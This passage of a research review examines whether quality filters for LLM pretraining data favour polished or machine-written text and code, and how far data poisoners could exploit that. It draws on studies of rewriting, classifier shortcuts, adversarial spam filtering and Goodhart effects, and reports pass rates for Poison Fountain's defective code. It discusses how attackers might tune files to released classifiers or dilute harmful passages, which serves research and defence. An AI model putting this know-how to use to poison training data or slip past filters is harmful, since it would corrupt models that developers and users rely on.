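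The result also depends on which clean files count as "similar". Suppose a filter keeps 60% of clean tutorial-style files but only 20% of clean files overall. If an attacker writes poison in the form of tutorials and the filter keeps 60% of it too, the enrichment ratio is 1 compared with clean tutorials but 3 compared with all clean files. The indifference view and the advantage view would both be correct here. The comparison with clean tutorials shows whether the filter can detect the harm, while the comparison with all clean files shows whether filtering raises the poisoned share of the training data.

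### Four questions that separate the views

The views make different predictions on four questions.

| Question | Advantage view | Barrier view | Indifference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do classifiers prefer polish? | Yes, even when the content is the same | They mainly penalise garbled or odd text | Perhaps, but equally for clean and poisoned files |
| Can an attacker aim at the score? | Yes, at little cost | Only by weakening the poison | Yes, but with no more success than an honest author |
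| Does bad code pass in practice? | More often than ordinary clean code | Much less often than clean code | About as often as clean code of the same kind |
| Does a better pass rate matter to the trained model? | Yes, because more of its training data is poisoned | Yes, because a low pass rate keeps poison scarce | Little, because the amount published matters more |

Researchers can test whether classifiers favour polished code by changing a file's presentation, but not its content, and scoring it again. Clearly higher scores for tidier versions would support the view that filters help an attacker, but wouldn't prove it, because a filter could score tidy files higher and still reject most poisoned files as unusual.

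Attackers should find it easiest to write files that score well when developers have released their classifiers, because they can then score a file before publishing it. To refute the barrier view, researchers would have to show both that the altered files score higher and that the poison still works in a model trained on them.

Whether poisoned code passes a filter in practice could depend on the kind of poison. A filter might remove nearly all machine-optimised text, treat defective code like any other code, and favour insecure code written as a tutorial. An average pass rate across all three would hide these differences.

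Graf and colleagues assess whether the pass rate matters by estimating how many documents an attacker must plant. If each planted document has a probability p of reaching the final training data, an attacker who wants n documents there must plant about n / p. Suppose the attacker needs 250, the number that was enough in the backdoor experiment mentioned earlier, and filtering is the only obstacle. The attacker would then need to plant about 417 documents at a pass rate of 60%, 1,250 at 20%, and 25,000 at 1%.

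A filter that cuts the number of poisoned files an attacker must publish from 1,250 to 417 helps the attacker little if publishing 1,250 was already easy. A filter that raises the number to 25,000 protects the model only if publishing that many is difficult or another step in the pipeline would catch them.

The answer also depends on whether a model responds to the number of poisoned documents or to their share of the data. If a filter passes 20% of both poisoned and clean files, the attacker has to publish five times as many files to get a given number into the training data, but the filter doesn't change the poisoned share.

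## Do the filters prefer polished or machine-written material?

In several experiments, learned filters for web text scored polished or machine-written documents higher than plain human-written ones. In others, the preference disappeared or reversed. All of these experiments used prose, so they are only indirect evidence about code filters.

A document's style, genre and authorship can each raise its score, and the three are often correlated. Style is presentation, such as layout, tone, comments and variable names. Genre is the kind of document, such as a tutorial, encyclopedia article or settings file. Authorship is whether a person or a language model wrote the document.

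Suppose a filter scores a chatbot's temperature-conversion function, which includes a description and a worked example, above a programmer's bare one-line version. The filter might be responding to the neat presentation, the resemblance to a textbook exercise, or patterns typical of the chatbot's code.

### Rewriting a page without changing its facts

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried to change the presentation of web pages without changing their content. They randomly sampled 100,000 pages from FineWeb, the collection from which FineWeb-Edu was selected, and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length.

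They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate how educational web text is: FineWeb-Edu's and two from Nvidia, named after the language models Mixtral and Nemotron. All three use the same encoder, which processes at most 512 tokens.

| Web-text classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
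| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts pages that scored 2 or less before rewriting. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz write in their abstract that the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision on about 7% of documents, but they don't explain why this differs from the figure in the table. The 7% might include pages that initially scored between 2 and 3, or it might be the Mixtral classifier's figure, attributed to FineWeb-Edu by mistake.

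FineWeb-Edu's average score moved least, but it did worst at a threshold of 4, where it let through about 1% of the rewritten pages. A stable average therefore does not guarantee few mistakes at the high thresholds that strict developers use.

These percentages can't be converted into enrichment ratios, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report neither the original pass rate nor the number of pages that fell below the threshold after rewriting. Suppose 10% of the original pages passed a filter, all of them still passed after rewriting, and another 6% of the sample newly passed. The pass rate would rise from 10% to 16%. If only the poisoned pages were rewritten, and they otherwise resembled the rest, the enrichment ratio would be 1.6.

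The effect of rewriting also varied widely between pages, which the averages don't show. A chatty review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, although the rewrite added no information about tea. That score is still below 3, but it would pass if a developer rounded to the nearest whole number. A post inviting people to reply to a haiku rose from -0.04 to 1.79. A description of a classroom exercise on binary code, which already scored 4.17, slipped to 4.15. In these examples, rewriting raised the scores of informal pages a lot but didn't help the page that already looked like teaching material.

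In a second experiment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas and scored them with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The rewritten pages scored higher on average in every area. Scores also varied by subject, and science pages were among the highest-scoring even before rewriting.

This is good evidence that a page can gain points without gaining information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of style. The tea review changed in both genre and authorship, because a language model reworded it and turned a personal review into something like a reference article. Separating these effects would take at least one more version of each page, such as a review that Qwen rewrote as another review.

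The content also changed slightly. For example, the rewritten page about binary code ends with a new sentence recommending the exercise to teachers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and describe their figures as approximate.

### Do annotator models cause the preference?

To check whether the problem starts with the annotator model, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 web pages using the rubric that FineWeb-Edu's developers had given their annotator model. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of FineWeb-Edu's annotator model.

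That is a big gap on a scale from 0 to 5, but the 100 pages were not a random sample. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then balanced the selection so that every rating from the language model was equally common. This overrepresented high ratings, which are rare in ordinary web text. Some of those ratings were probably too high by chance, and a second rater, human or machine, would tend to score such pages lower. The gap across all web pages could be smaller.

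The gap also shows only that the language model rated generously. If it added 0.77 points to every page's score, more pages would pass a fixed threshold, but their ranking wouldn't change and polished pages would gain no advantage over plain ones. An attacker would benefit if an annotator model were more generous to polished pages than to plain ones with the same content. To test for that, the students would have to rate both versions of each page, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz don't report separate gaps for originals and rewrites.

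More specific evidence comes from language models that judge online comments. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were common, and had language models write new comments on the same videos. For 30 videos, people rated small sets of comments from each source from 1 to 5. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated the same sets.

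The human raters found no significant difference between human and machine comments in appropriateness or fit with the video, but the model judges rated machine comments written without guidance about themes higher on both. The human raters found human comments much more natural, giving them an average of 4.28 compared with 2.74 for comments from a single model. The model judges found no significant difference in naturalness.

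But the model raters didn't favour machine writing on every criterion. They rated human comments as more authentic, while the human raters saw no significant difference. An annotator model may therefore prefer machine text if its rubric rewards being on topic and appropriate, but not if it rewards authenticity.

Rating a comment section is very different from rating a program, and these judges are much newer than Llama 3 70B, Stack-Edu's annotator model. The closest evidence for code is still *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, but the models in that paper judged correctness rather than educational value.

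### Exam questions and the effect of genre

A document can score highly without being polished. *Gaperon*'s developers showed this by hiding 35 test questions among 99,965 ordinary documents from FineWeb: 15 from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (difficult science questions). Each question became a separate document, along with its solution and any answer choices. The developers then ranked all 100,000 documents with each of four web-text classifiers.

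DCLM's classifier put all 25 of the MMLU and GSM8K questions it scored in the top 5% of documents, where a random ranking would have put only about one. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank the questions highly, while *Gaperon*'s own classifier didn't raise them much.

*Gaperon* attributes this to what each classifier was trained to treat as good. DCLM's reference set consists of instructions with answers and posts that explain things simply, so a short question followed by a solution looks much like its good examples. FineWeb-Edu's rubric scores pages on how useful they would be in school, which also suits exam questions. *Gaperon*'s rubric covers accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, none of which requires a question and an answer.

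Genre explains this better than style does. *Gaperon*'s rubric rewards clear and grammatical writing, so if good writing were why the questions scored well with DCLM's classifier, they should also have scored well with *Gaperon*'s. Machine authorship is also an unlikely explanation, because people wrote most of these questions.

The test was small, and the four classifiers differ in design as well as in training data. A stronger test would compare classifiers that differ only in their reference set or rubric.

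The same developers also searched for MMLU questions in the training data of two generations of the open model OLMo. About 1% of the questions had exact matches in the first generation's data, and 24% had them in the second's. The second generation used data that DCLM's classifier had filtered, so any preference the classifier has for exam questions could have contributed to the increase. But the two datasets drew on different sources, and some matches were only generic phrases.

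Developers have a reason to use classifiers with this preference. *Gaperon*'s developers observed that the classifiers that helped models learn most from a given amount of data also ranked test questions highest. Their own models, trained on text selected for general writing quality, wrote well but scored poorly on standard tests.

Code filters could share this preference, since some already favour files that resemble short coding tests. Such a file might score well even if its function doesn't work.

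### Shortcuts and the highest scores

A classifier can also learn to reward a trait its developers did not intend. Nait Saada and colleagues trained a web-text classifier to distinguish OpenOrca, a collection of questions and answers produced with the help of GPT models, from ordinary web pages. OpenOrca's documents were shorter than the web pages, and the classifier learned to give short documents higher scores. A classifier trained with KnowledgePile as its reference set did not favour short documents.

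They describe the repair in two ways. In their main account, they retrained the classifier using only OpenOrca documents above a minimum length. In a figure caption, they write that the preference remained after they filtered OpenOrca by length, and disappeared only when they chose shorter web pages for comparison. Both methods are meant to keep the classifier from using length to tell the good examples from the ordinary ones.

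A length shortcut might explain part of *Gaperon*'s result as well. Exam questions are short, and DCLM's reference set includes a collection of instructions and answers similar to OpenOrca. Neither group tested this. Length probably doesn't explain why scores rose after Wikipedia-style rewriting, though, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz told their model to keep each page about the same length.

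The same thing could happen with code. If the synthetic files in Wei and colleagues' reference set had more comments than ordinary public code, their classifier could have learned to give higher scores to files with more comments, even though no rubric listed comments as a criterion.

Nait Saada and colleagues also trained small language models on progressively smaller, higher-scoring portions of a web crawl. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well it predicted text from the reference set. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy, but for most reference sets it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text, even though the filter was supposed to select similar text. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference set, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text less well than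 a model trained on unfiltered data.

To see why, they divided KnowledgePile into ten groups according to the classifier's scores. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The filter favoured the part of the reference set that least resembled ordinary web text, as expected from the ratio described in the previous section. That part happened to be more similar to the science questions, so accuracy rose.

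They then proposed a test of whether one dataset is really cleaner than another. Train one model on the supposedly clean data and another on the dirty data, then test both on the dirty data. The clean dataset passes if

L(model trained on clean, dirty data) ≤ L(model trained on dirty, dirty data)

where L is the average error in predicting the next token. This might seem impossible, since the second model has practised on exactly the kind of text in the test. But training is imperfect, and a model can learn more from clear examples than from messy ones. When Nait Saada and colleagues deliberately scrambled the words in some documents, datasets with less scrambling usually did pass.

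Datasets ranked by classifier score did not follow this pattern. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%, and the bottom 30% better than models trained on the bottom 30%. Nait Saada and colleagues therefore advise against using these filters to pick out "a tiny 'golden' subset".

Following that advice would also limit how much a filter can help an attacker, since lenient filters leave little room for enrichment.

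The same researchers found that strict filters still have advantages for developers. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of a web crawl, then used that selection as a new reference set and filtered again to keep only the top 1%. A model trained on the result scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20% selection. A developer who cares mainly about benchmark results might reasonably choose the stricter filter, even though the evidence that it finds better text is weaker.

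### Does machine authorship matter by itself?

The best evidence against a general preference for machine-written text comes from the YouTube comments. Tripto and colleagues combined comments into longer documents and scored them with the NemoCurator Nemotron classifier, one of the three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested. The educational scores of human and machine comments were low and similarly distributed.

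The classifier's average score rose from 1.18 to 1.59 when a language model turned web pages into encyclopedia-style articles, but comments that language models wrote in the usual style of comments had no clear advantage. The higher scores therefore seem more likely to come from style or genre than from machine authorship.

The contrast isn't conclusive, because the comments scored so low that a small preference might have been hard to see. Tripto and colleagues also used slightly different methods to combine the human comments into documents than they used for the machine comments, and the machine comments were new texts rather than rewrites of human ones.

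A second classifier, which sorts documents into low, medium and high quality, did show a difference. It rated most machine comments written without guidance about themes as medium, while human comments were more spread out. Discarding only low-quality documents might therefore keep a larger share of the machine comments than of the human ones, but keeping only high-quality documents might not. Whether machine text has an advantage could depend on the classifier and the threshold.

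Filters can remove more machine-written text when it is repetitive. Before comparing quality scores, Tripto and colleagues applied heuristic filters for readability, unusual tokens and predictability, and removed near-duplicates. A larger share of the human comments survived than of most kinds of machine comment. Machine comments from several models, each given guidance about what to discuss, survived about as well as the human ones and were also the most varied.

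Research on search systems provides more evidence, because it has compared human passages with machine rewrites of them. Researchers found that retrieval models, which use encoders to find the passages most relevant to a question or statement, ranked machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026) later investigated, in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, whether this preference was always present or came from training.

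The study used two datasets, SciFact, which contains scientific claims and research abstracts, and NQ320K, which contains questions and passages that answer them. Each human-written passage also had a version generated by the language model Llama 2. The retrieval models searched a collection containing both versions.

The table gives their results for one retrieval model, Contriever, after different kinds of training. Each number is roughly the percentage of searches in which the human or machine version of the correct passage ranked first.

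| Training | SciFact: human | SciFact: machine | NQ320K: human | NQ320K: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervised training | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| MS MARCO, a general search dataset | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| Human passages from the test dataset | 26.0 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 14.6 |
| Machine rewrites from the test dataset | 20.0 | 36.0 | 22.1 | 36.7 |

Contriever initially favoured human passages. Training on MS MARCO reversed the preference, while training on NQ320K's human passages made it nearly three times as likely to put the human version first. When Xion and Nejdl trained it on machine rewrites of those passages instead, it favoured machine text. The effect of machine authorship on the rankings evidently depended on the training data.

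Training on human text did not guarantee a preference for human text. After training on SciFact's human-written abstracts, Contriever still ranked the machine-written versions first more often. Xion and Nejdl don't know why some human-written datasets have this effect.

They trained four retrieval models on MS MARCO and tested each on both datasets. The machine version came first more often in seven of the eight cases, and the human text came first slightly more often in the other. Length may also have affected the results, because the machine rewrites of the NQ320K passages were about 13% shorter on average.

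Xion and Nejdl found evidence against the popular explanation that retrieval models favour machine-written text because it tends to be more predictable. They attached a word-prediction component to each retrieval model's encoder and measured which version of a passage was more predictable to that encoder. Retrieval models scored the more predictable version as more relevant about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for one version of Contriever on SciFact.

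Some quality filters are built on retrieval models. The three educational classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested all use an encoder from Arctic-Embed, a family of models built for retrieval. According to Nait Saada and colleagues, Arctic-Embed also underlies Python-edu, an educational selection of Python code. Xion and Nejdl did not test that encoder, but their results suggest that a code classifier trained on machine-written good examples, like the one Wei and colleagues chose, is more likely to favour machine-written code than one trained on ratings of human files. This prediction has not yet been tested.

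### A test for code filters

None of these experiments compares human and machine-written code under Stack-Edu, Seed-Coder or a similar scorer. Stack-Edu probably scores commented code higher, because comments are one of the criteria in its rubric. It is less clear how much higher, or whether machine-written code gets an additional benefit.

Outside researchers could answer these questions by running a paired test on the classifiers that Hugging Face and OpenBMB have released. They could start with several hundred working programs that people wrote before coding assistants became common. These should include ordinary utilities as well as textbook exercises, and each program would need unit tests.

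The researchers would then prepare eight versions of each program, one for each combination of plain or polished style, utility or lesson, and human or machine writer. People and language models would follow the same instructions. The researchers would have to correct or leave out any version that failed the unit tests, so that differences in behaviour didn't affect the comparison.

The effect of authorship would be the average of

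s(machine version) − s(human version)

over all pairs with the same program, style and genre, where s is the filter's score. The researchers could calculate the effects of style and genre in the same way. They could also see whether the effects depend on each other, for instance if polish adds more points to a lesson than to a utility.

Hugging Face's C++ classifier cuts off long files, so a long introductory comment could push some of the program past the limit. The score might then change because the classifier processed less code, even if comments themselves had no effect. Using programs that fit within the limit in all eight versions would avoid this.

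Average scores wouldn't be enough, because a filter accepts or rejects programs at a score threshold. Suppose 300 of 1,000 plain programs pass. After polishing, 80 that had failed pass, and 20 that had passed fail. The pass rate rises from 30% to 36%, so the polished programs pass 1.2 times as often, even if the average score has barely changed. The researchers should repeat this calculation at the thresholds that developers use.

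It would help to have the annotator model and some experienced programmers rate the same files. If the annotator model's ratings rose as much as the classifier's, the classifier would be reproducing the annotator model's preference. If only the classifier's scores rose, it would probably have learned a shortcut. The programmers' ratings would show whether the annotator model was responding to real improvements in readability or rating polished code higher than people would.

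The researchers could then add a harmless mistake to each program, such as the missing brackets in the temperature function, and score the programs again. Suppose polish raised a program's score by 0.5 points and the mistake lowered it by 0.02. A polished but broken program would then outscore a plain, working one. This test would measure sensitivity to simple errors, so the results might not apply to security holes or backdoors.

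The cause of any preference would also affect how long an attacker could benefit from it. If the preference were entirely due to style, the attacker's advantage would shrink as honest programmers tidied their own code, with or without a coding assistant.

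## Can an attacker aim at the score?

A filter can be vulnerable even if it does not generally score polished code higher. An attacker only needs to find features that raise the score without reducing the harm, then write files with those features. Developers of spam filters faced this problem two decades ago, and their theory is a good starting point for code filters.

### Spam filtering as a game

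Ordinary classification methods assume that the data won't change in response to the classifier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, replaced this assumption with a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can turn a malicious message x into a different message x′, but every change has a cost, such as weakening the sales pitch. Getting the message accepted is worth a fixed amount ΔU. The adversary's best plan is to find the cheapest version that the classifier would accept, and to use it only if

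W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W is the total cost of the changes. A spammer gains nothing by disguising an advertisement so thoroughly that nobody can tell what it is selling.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could make up to 20 word changes to each, and 408 when the changes had to roughly preserve the meaning. A filter that accounted for the spammer's best plan missed 93 in the first case and 164 in the second, and blocked no more legitimate mail than before.

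That recovery depended on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer didn't realise the filter had changed. When the two sides kept adapting to each other, the filter's performance swung between two levels without settling.

Developers who publish a code classifier and never update it are in the same position as the standard filter, because the attacker can take as long as necessary to respond. Spam filters at least learn from labelled spam, whereas the annotator models behind Stack-Edu and Seed-Coder rated how useful or readable files were. If a harmful file looks useful and readable, the attacker may not need to do anything to evade the classifier.

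Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers rarely know how a filter works inside. They asked how much a spammer could learn just by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. Their central quantity is the minimal adversarial cost,

MAC(c, a) = the smallest a(x) among all messages x that classifier c accepts

where a(x) is the cost of sending x instead of the message the spammer would ideally send. An attacker defeats the classifier efficiently by finding a message at or near this minimum without needing an explosive number of queries as the classifier gets bigger.

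They proved that attackers can get past linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, using close to the smallest change needed. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to that minimum as they like. If each feature is simply present or absent and every change counts equally, the attacker never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. Here, even determining whether a particular feature ever matters can be intractable, but the attacker doesn't need to know. Keeping the weights secret therefore does little to stop an attacker who can test the filter freely. Some other classifiers are much harder to defeat, for instance if they accept so few inputs that finding the one that requires the least change takes a lucky guess.

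Lowd and Meek also tested filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of word changes needed to disguise a message ranged from 10 to 34, depending on the filter and the vocabulary available to the attacker, and the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. The search failed to start in 16.3% of runs against one type of filter and 27.6% against the other.

The averaged fastText score described earlier is close to the linear case. Let cᵢ = w · vᵢ + b be the contribution of the i-th word or n-gram. Before the final squeeze into the range from 0 to 1, the score is the average of these contributions. A file passes if the average is at least some value τ, which is the same as requiring

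(c₁ − τ) + (c₂ − τ) + … + (cₙ − τ) ≥ 0

Each word or n-gram thus adds a fixed amount every time it appears. Lowd and Meek's theorems don't apply exactly, because the features are counts and changing one word also changes the n-grams around it. They don't cover encoder-based filters such as Stack-Edu's, because an encoder's output isn't a simple sum over words. An attack on an encoder-based filter may still succeed, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

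### One score for a whole file

Averaging also makes a document's score a poor guide to any one part of it. Suppose a document has N words with an average contribution of c, and someone adds a passage of m words with an average contribution of d. The document's average changes by

m / (N + m) × (d − c)

Suppose a document has 950 words that average +1, and a 50-word passage that averages −3 is added to it. On its own, the passage would get a final score of about 0.05 out of 1, which nearly any threshold would reject. Adding it to the document lowers the average only from 1.0 to 0.8, and the final score from 0.73 to 0.69. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the whole document, including the passage it would have rejected separately.

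The same arithmetic can work against an attacker. If the document's words averaged −1, adding 50 words that averaged +3 would raise the average only to −0.8, and the document would still fail.

Graf and colleagues simulated a web page and added a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page scored about 0.003, roughly 300 times the threshold for its topic. Dilution only partly explains this result, because the threshold was very low and the classifier was never meant to check facts.

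### Selecting too hard on a proxy

A quality score is a proxy for something developers care about but can't easily measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists four forms of the law, and only one of them involves adversaries who game the proxy. Developers can run into the others without an attacker, just by selecting too strictly.

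The simplest form comes from random error. Suppose a file's score is its true quality X plus unrelated noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that files with a score of s then have an average true quality of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance. If quality and noise vary equally, a file that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. Higher-scoring files are still better in this model, but the score overstates their quality by more and more.

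Real proxies can behave worse. Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which predict how much people will like a chatbot's answer. They treated one large reward model as the true standard and trained other, mostly much smaller ones to imitate it, much as quality classifiers imitate annotator models. Then they had a language model write n answers to each question and kept the one that the imitation scored highest. This is similar to a filter that keeps the top 1/n of files. As n grew, the true score of the chosen answers rose and then fell, following the curve

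R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond that point, stricter selection makes the answers worse, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls overoptimisation. Proxies trained on more data were generally less prone to this.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) found the same rise and fall with a filter for web text. Gao used a fastText classifier to discard between 41% and 93% of documents, then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of what remained. As filtering became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks improved and then declined, and for almost every task the strictest filter did not produce the best model. Strict filtering also reduced the share of text resembling books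 and medical abstracts. Gao attributes the decline to the classifier increasingly selecting documents that only superficially resembled its good examples.

How selective a developer can safely be depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between proxy and goal fades very slowly among the top-scoring items. If huge errors are more common, it can become negative, so that higher scores mean worse items. As a rough guide for such cases, they suggest keeping at least a fraction

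√(1/ρ² − 1)

of the items, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. Even a correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping no less than the top 14%. Wei and colleagues kept about 3% of their code, which by this rule would need a correlation above 0.999. But their filter did improve benchmark results, so its errors may be less extreme than the rule assumes, at least for what those benchmarks measure.

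An attacker can deliberately make large scoring errors common. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, a proxy's most extreme errors occur among the worst items, and stricter selection can in theory do unlimited damage. Poisoned files with high scores would be errors of this kind, although the number of files the attacker publishes would limit the damage.

Developers could avoid some of this by filtering less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text. A developer who gave up quality scores would leave attackers no score to aim at, but would also lose whatever protection the filter provided. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that harmful documents could look identical to good ones, but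 say they did not find many in their web data.

### What limits the attacker

A high score helps an attacker only if the file still parses, because some pipelines check syntax, and still teaches a model the unwanted behaviour. In Dalvi and colleagues' terms, W is the loss of that teaching effect. The loss might be small for edits to comments and layout, which don't change what the code does when it runs. But a model learns from comments as well as code, so these edits could also change what it learns.

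The quality classifier is also only one of several filters that a poisoned page must pass. In Graf and colleagues' simulation with web comments, 28.8% of pages passed the heuristic filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, which left 5.5% of the original pages. If an attacker could get every page that reached the classifier past it, that share would rise only to about 11.6%.

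Near-duplicate removal prevents an attacker from getting hundreds of slightly altered copies of one high-scoring file into the training data. Graf and colleagues expect language models to weaken this defence by making varied documents easy to produce.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite documents before training, which can remove the poison. When Graf and colleagues tested this on simulated web pages, claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of pages. In a separate test with a backdoor, the trigger survived in 6.7%. If the same holds for code, rewriting would protect better against backdoors than against ordinary bad advice.

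The biggest difference from spam is how much feedback the attacker gets. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers needed to query the filter thousands of times. Someone targeting a secret pipeline can't query its filter directly, and can only publish code, wait for a new model and test how it behaves. If the model's behaviour hasn't changed, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the files, a filter removed them, or the model learned nothing from them. Lowd and Meek left open how much an attacker could learn by observation alone, and whether knowledge of a filter would still be useful after its developers retrained it.

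### Open and secret pipelines

Albalak and colleagues point out that many of the organisations that know most about data selection don't share their methods. An attacker who targets one of them doesn't know the classifier, the keep threshold or the earlier steps. Secrecy may still be a weak defence if the hidden filter resembles a public one. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewritten web pages scored higher on all three classifiers they tested, although those classifiers shared an encoder. But *Gaperon*'s classifiers disagreed sharply about exam questions, so files written to suit one filter won't necessarily suit another.

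Open pipelines weaken several of the limits. Attackers can run a released classifier on their own files as often as they like and see each file's score, while Lowd and Meek's attacker saw only whether the filter accepted the file. They can also test their files against published heuristic filters. They still have to keep the poison effective and avoid near-copies, and they have to train a model to learn whether it would absorb the poison. Graf and colleagues consider it an open question how much attackers could gain from the extra information.

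Openness also helps defenders. Lowd and Meek argue that studying a classifier's vulnerabilities is the only way to fix them, and outside researchers can study Stack-Edu's filter but not a secret one. Developers could also publish a classifier, then retrain it with new annotations before building the next dataset. Files tuned to the old version might then lose some of their advantage.

None of the studies described so far optimised code against a code quality classifier, though others may have. The closest evidence comes from web text and is mixed. Restyling whole pages raised many of their scores, but when Graf and colleagues tuned short comments to an open pipeline, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. Dilution could explain the difference, because a short comment is only a small part of the text being scored. An attacker who writes a whole code file would not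 have that problem.

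## Does defective or poisoned code pass real filtering pipelines?

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) called it plausible that a dedicated attacker could get around a fixed list of filters, and asked for tests of how well different filters work. Zhang and colleagues have come closest to providing such a test for code. They collected the output of Poison Fountain, checked a sample by hand for errors, and ran all the output through filters like those developers use. Most of the code was faulty, and nearly all of it passed. But the code filters were fixed rules, and the study's results for learned classifiers concern text.

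### What Poison Fountain produces

When Futurism reported the launch in January 2026, the project's aim was already on its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Website owners take part by forwarding requests from AI companies' crawlers to the service, which answers each one with newly generated text or code. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, so any measurement describes the service only as it was when tested.

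Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, 98% of them unique. They classified 1,003 as code and 968 as text, and excluded 29 that were mixed or unreadable. The median code sample has 130 lines and four functions, compared with 66 lines and two functions for files from The Stack. Most of the text imitates technical documentation.

Three members of the team then read 164 of the code documents and 158 of the text documents. They looked for functions or types that don't exist, misuse of real ones, false statements of fact, and broken logic. By majority vote, 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents had at least one defect. Among the code documents, 57.9% misused real functions or types and 56.7% had broken logic, and many had both. The readers' agreement was 0.92 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

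The readers could find no defect in a third of the code, which is a little surprising for a service built to produce bad data. The generator may have left those samples intact, or the faults may be too subtle to spot by reading.

The audit also had no control group. Ordinary public code contains bugs too, and the readers did not check any GitHub files in the same way, so we can't tell from the 66.5% how much worse Poison Fountain's code is than the code developers already collect.

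### Honest mistakes in filtered code

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, partly show what ordinary code looks like after rule-based filtering. They used an archive of nearly all public version histories to find files in The Stack v2 that somebody had later corrected. They counted a file as buggy if a programmer described a change to it with a word such as "fix" or "bug". In a check of 20 such changes, three were not clearly bug fixes.

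In the full dataset, 17.3% of files had a newer version, and about 17.3% of those had received a fix, so roughly 3.0% of all files were later fixed. In the smallest version of the dataset, after deduplication and heuristic filters, the corresponding figures were 10.2% and 14.4%, or roughly 1.5% of all files. If the two dataset versions were a simple before and after, the enrichment ratio for known-buggy files would be about 0.5.

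That would be a mild barrier, but the comparison is rough. The smaller version covers 17 programming languages instead of more than 600, and only about a quarter of its files appear in the list that Jahanshahi and Mockus used for the full dataset. The measure also misses any bug that hasn't been fixed. Most files in both versions had never been revised, which Jahanshahi and Mockus take as a sign that the code is little used and its quality untested.

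They then searched the whole filtered version and found 19,944 files, about one in 4,400, whose later versions fix a publicly catalogued security vulnerability. These vulnerabilities were presumably accidental, and the heuristic filters had no way to detect them.

### Poison Fountain code and the StarCoder2 rules

For their code test, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the StarCoder2 pipeline, which removes near-duplicates and applies the heuristic filters described earlier. They ran three collections through it: the Poison Fountain code, files from The Stack, and unfiltered files from 104 GitHub repositories with 5 to 500 stars.

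| Code tested | Files | Pass rate under StarCoder2's heuristic filters | Enrichment ratio for Poison Fountain against this collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 1,003 | 93.6% | |
| Raw GitHub | 2,000 | 95.0% | 0.99 |
| The Stack | 2,000 | 95.3% | 0.98 |

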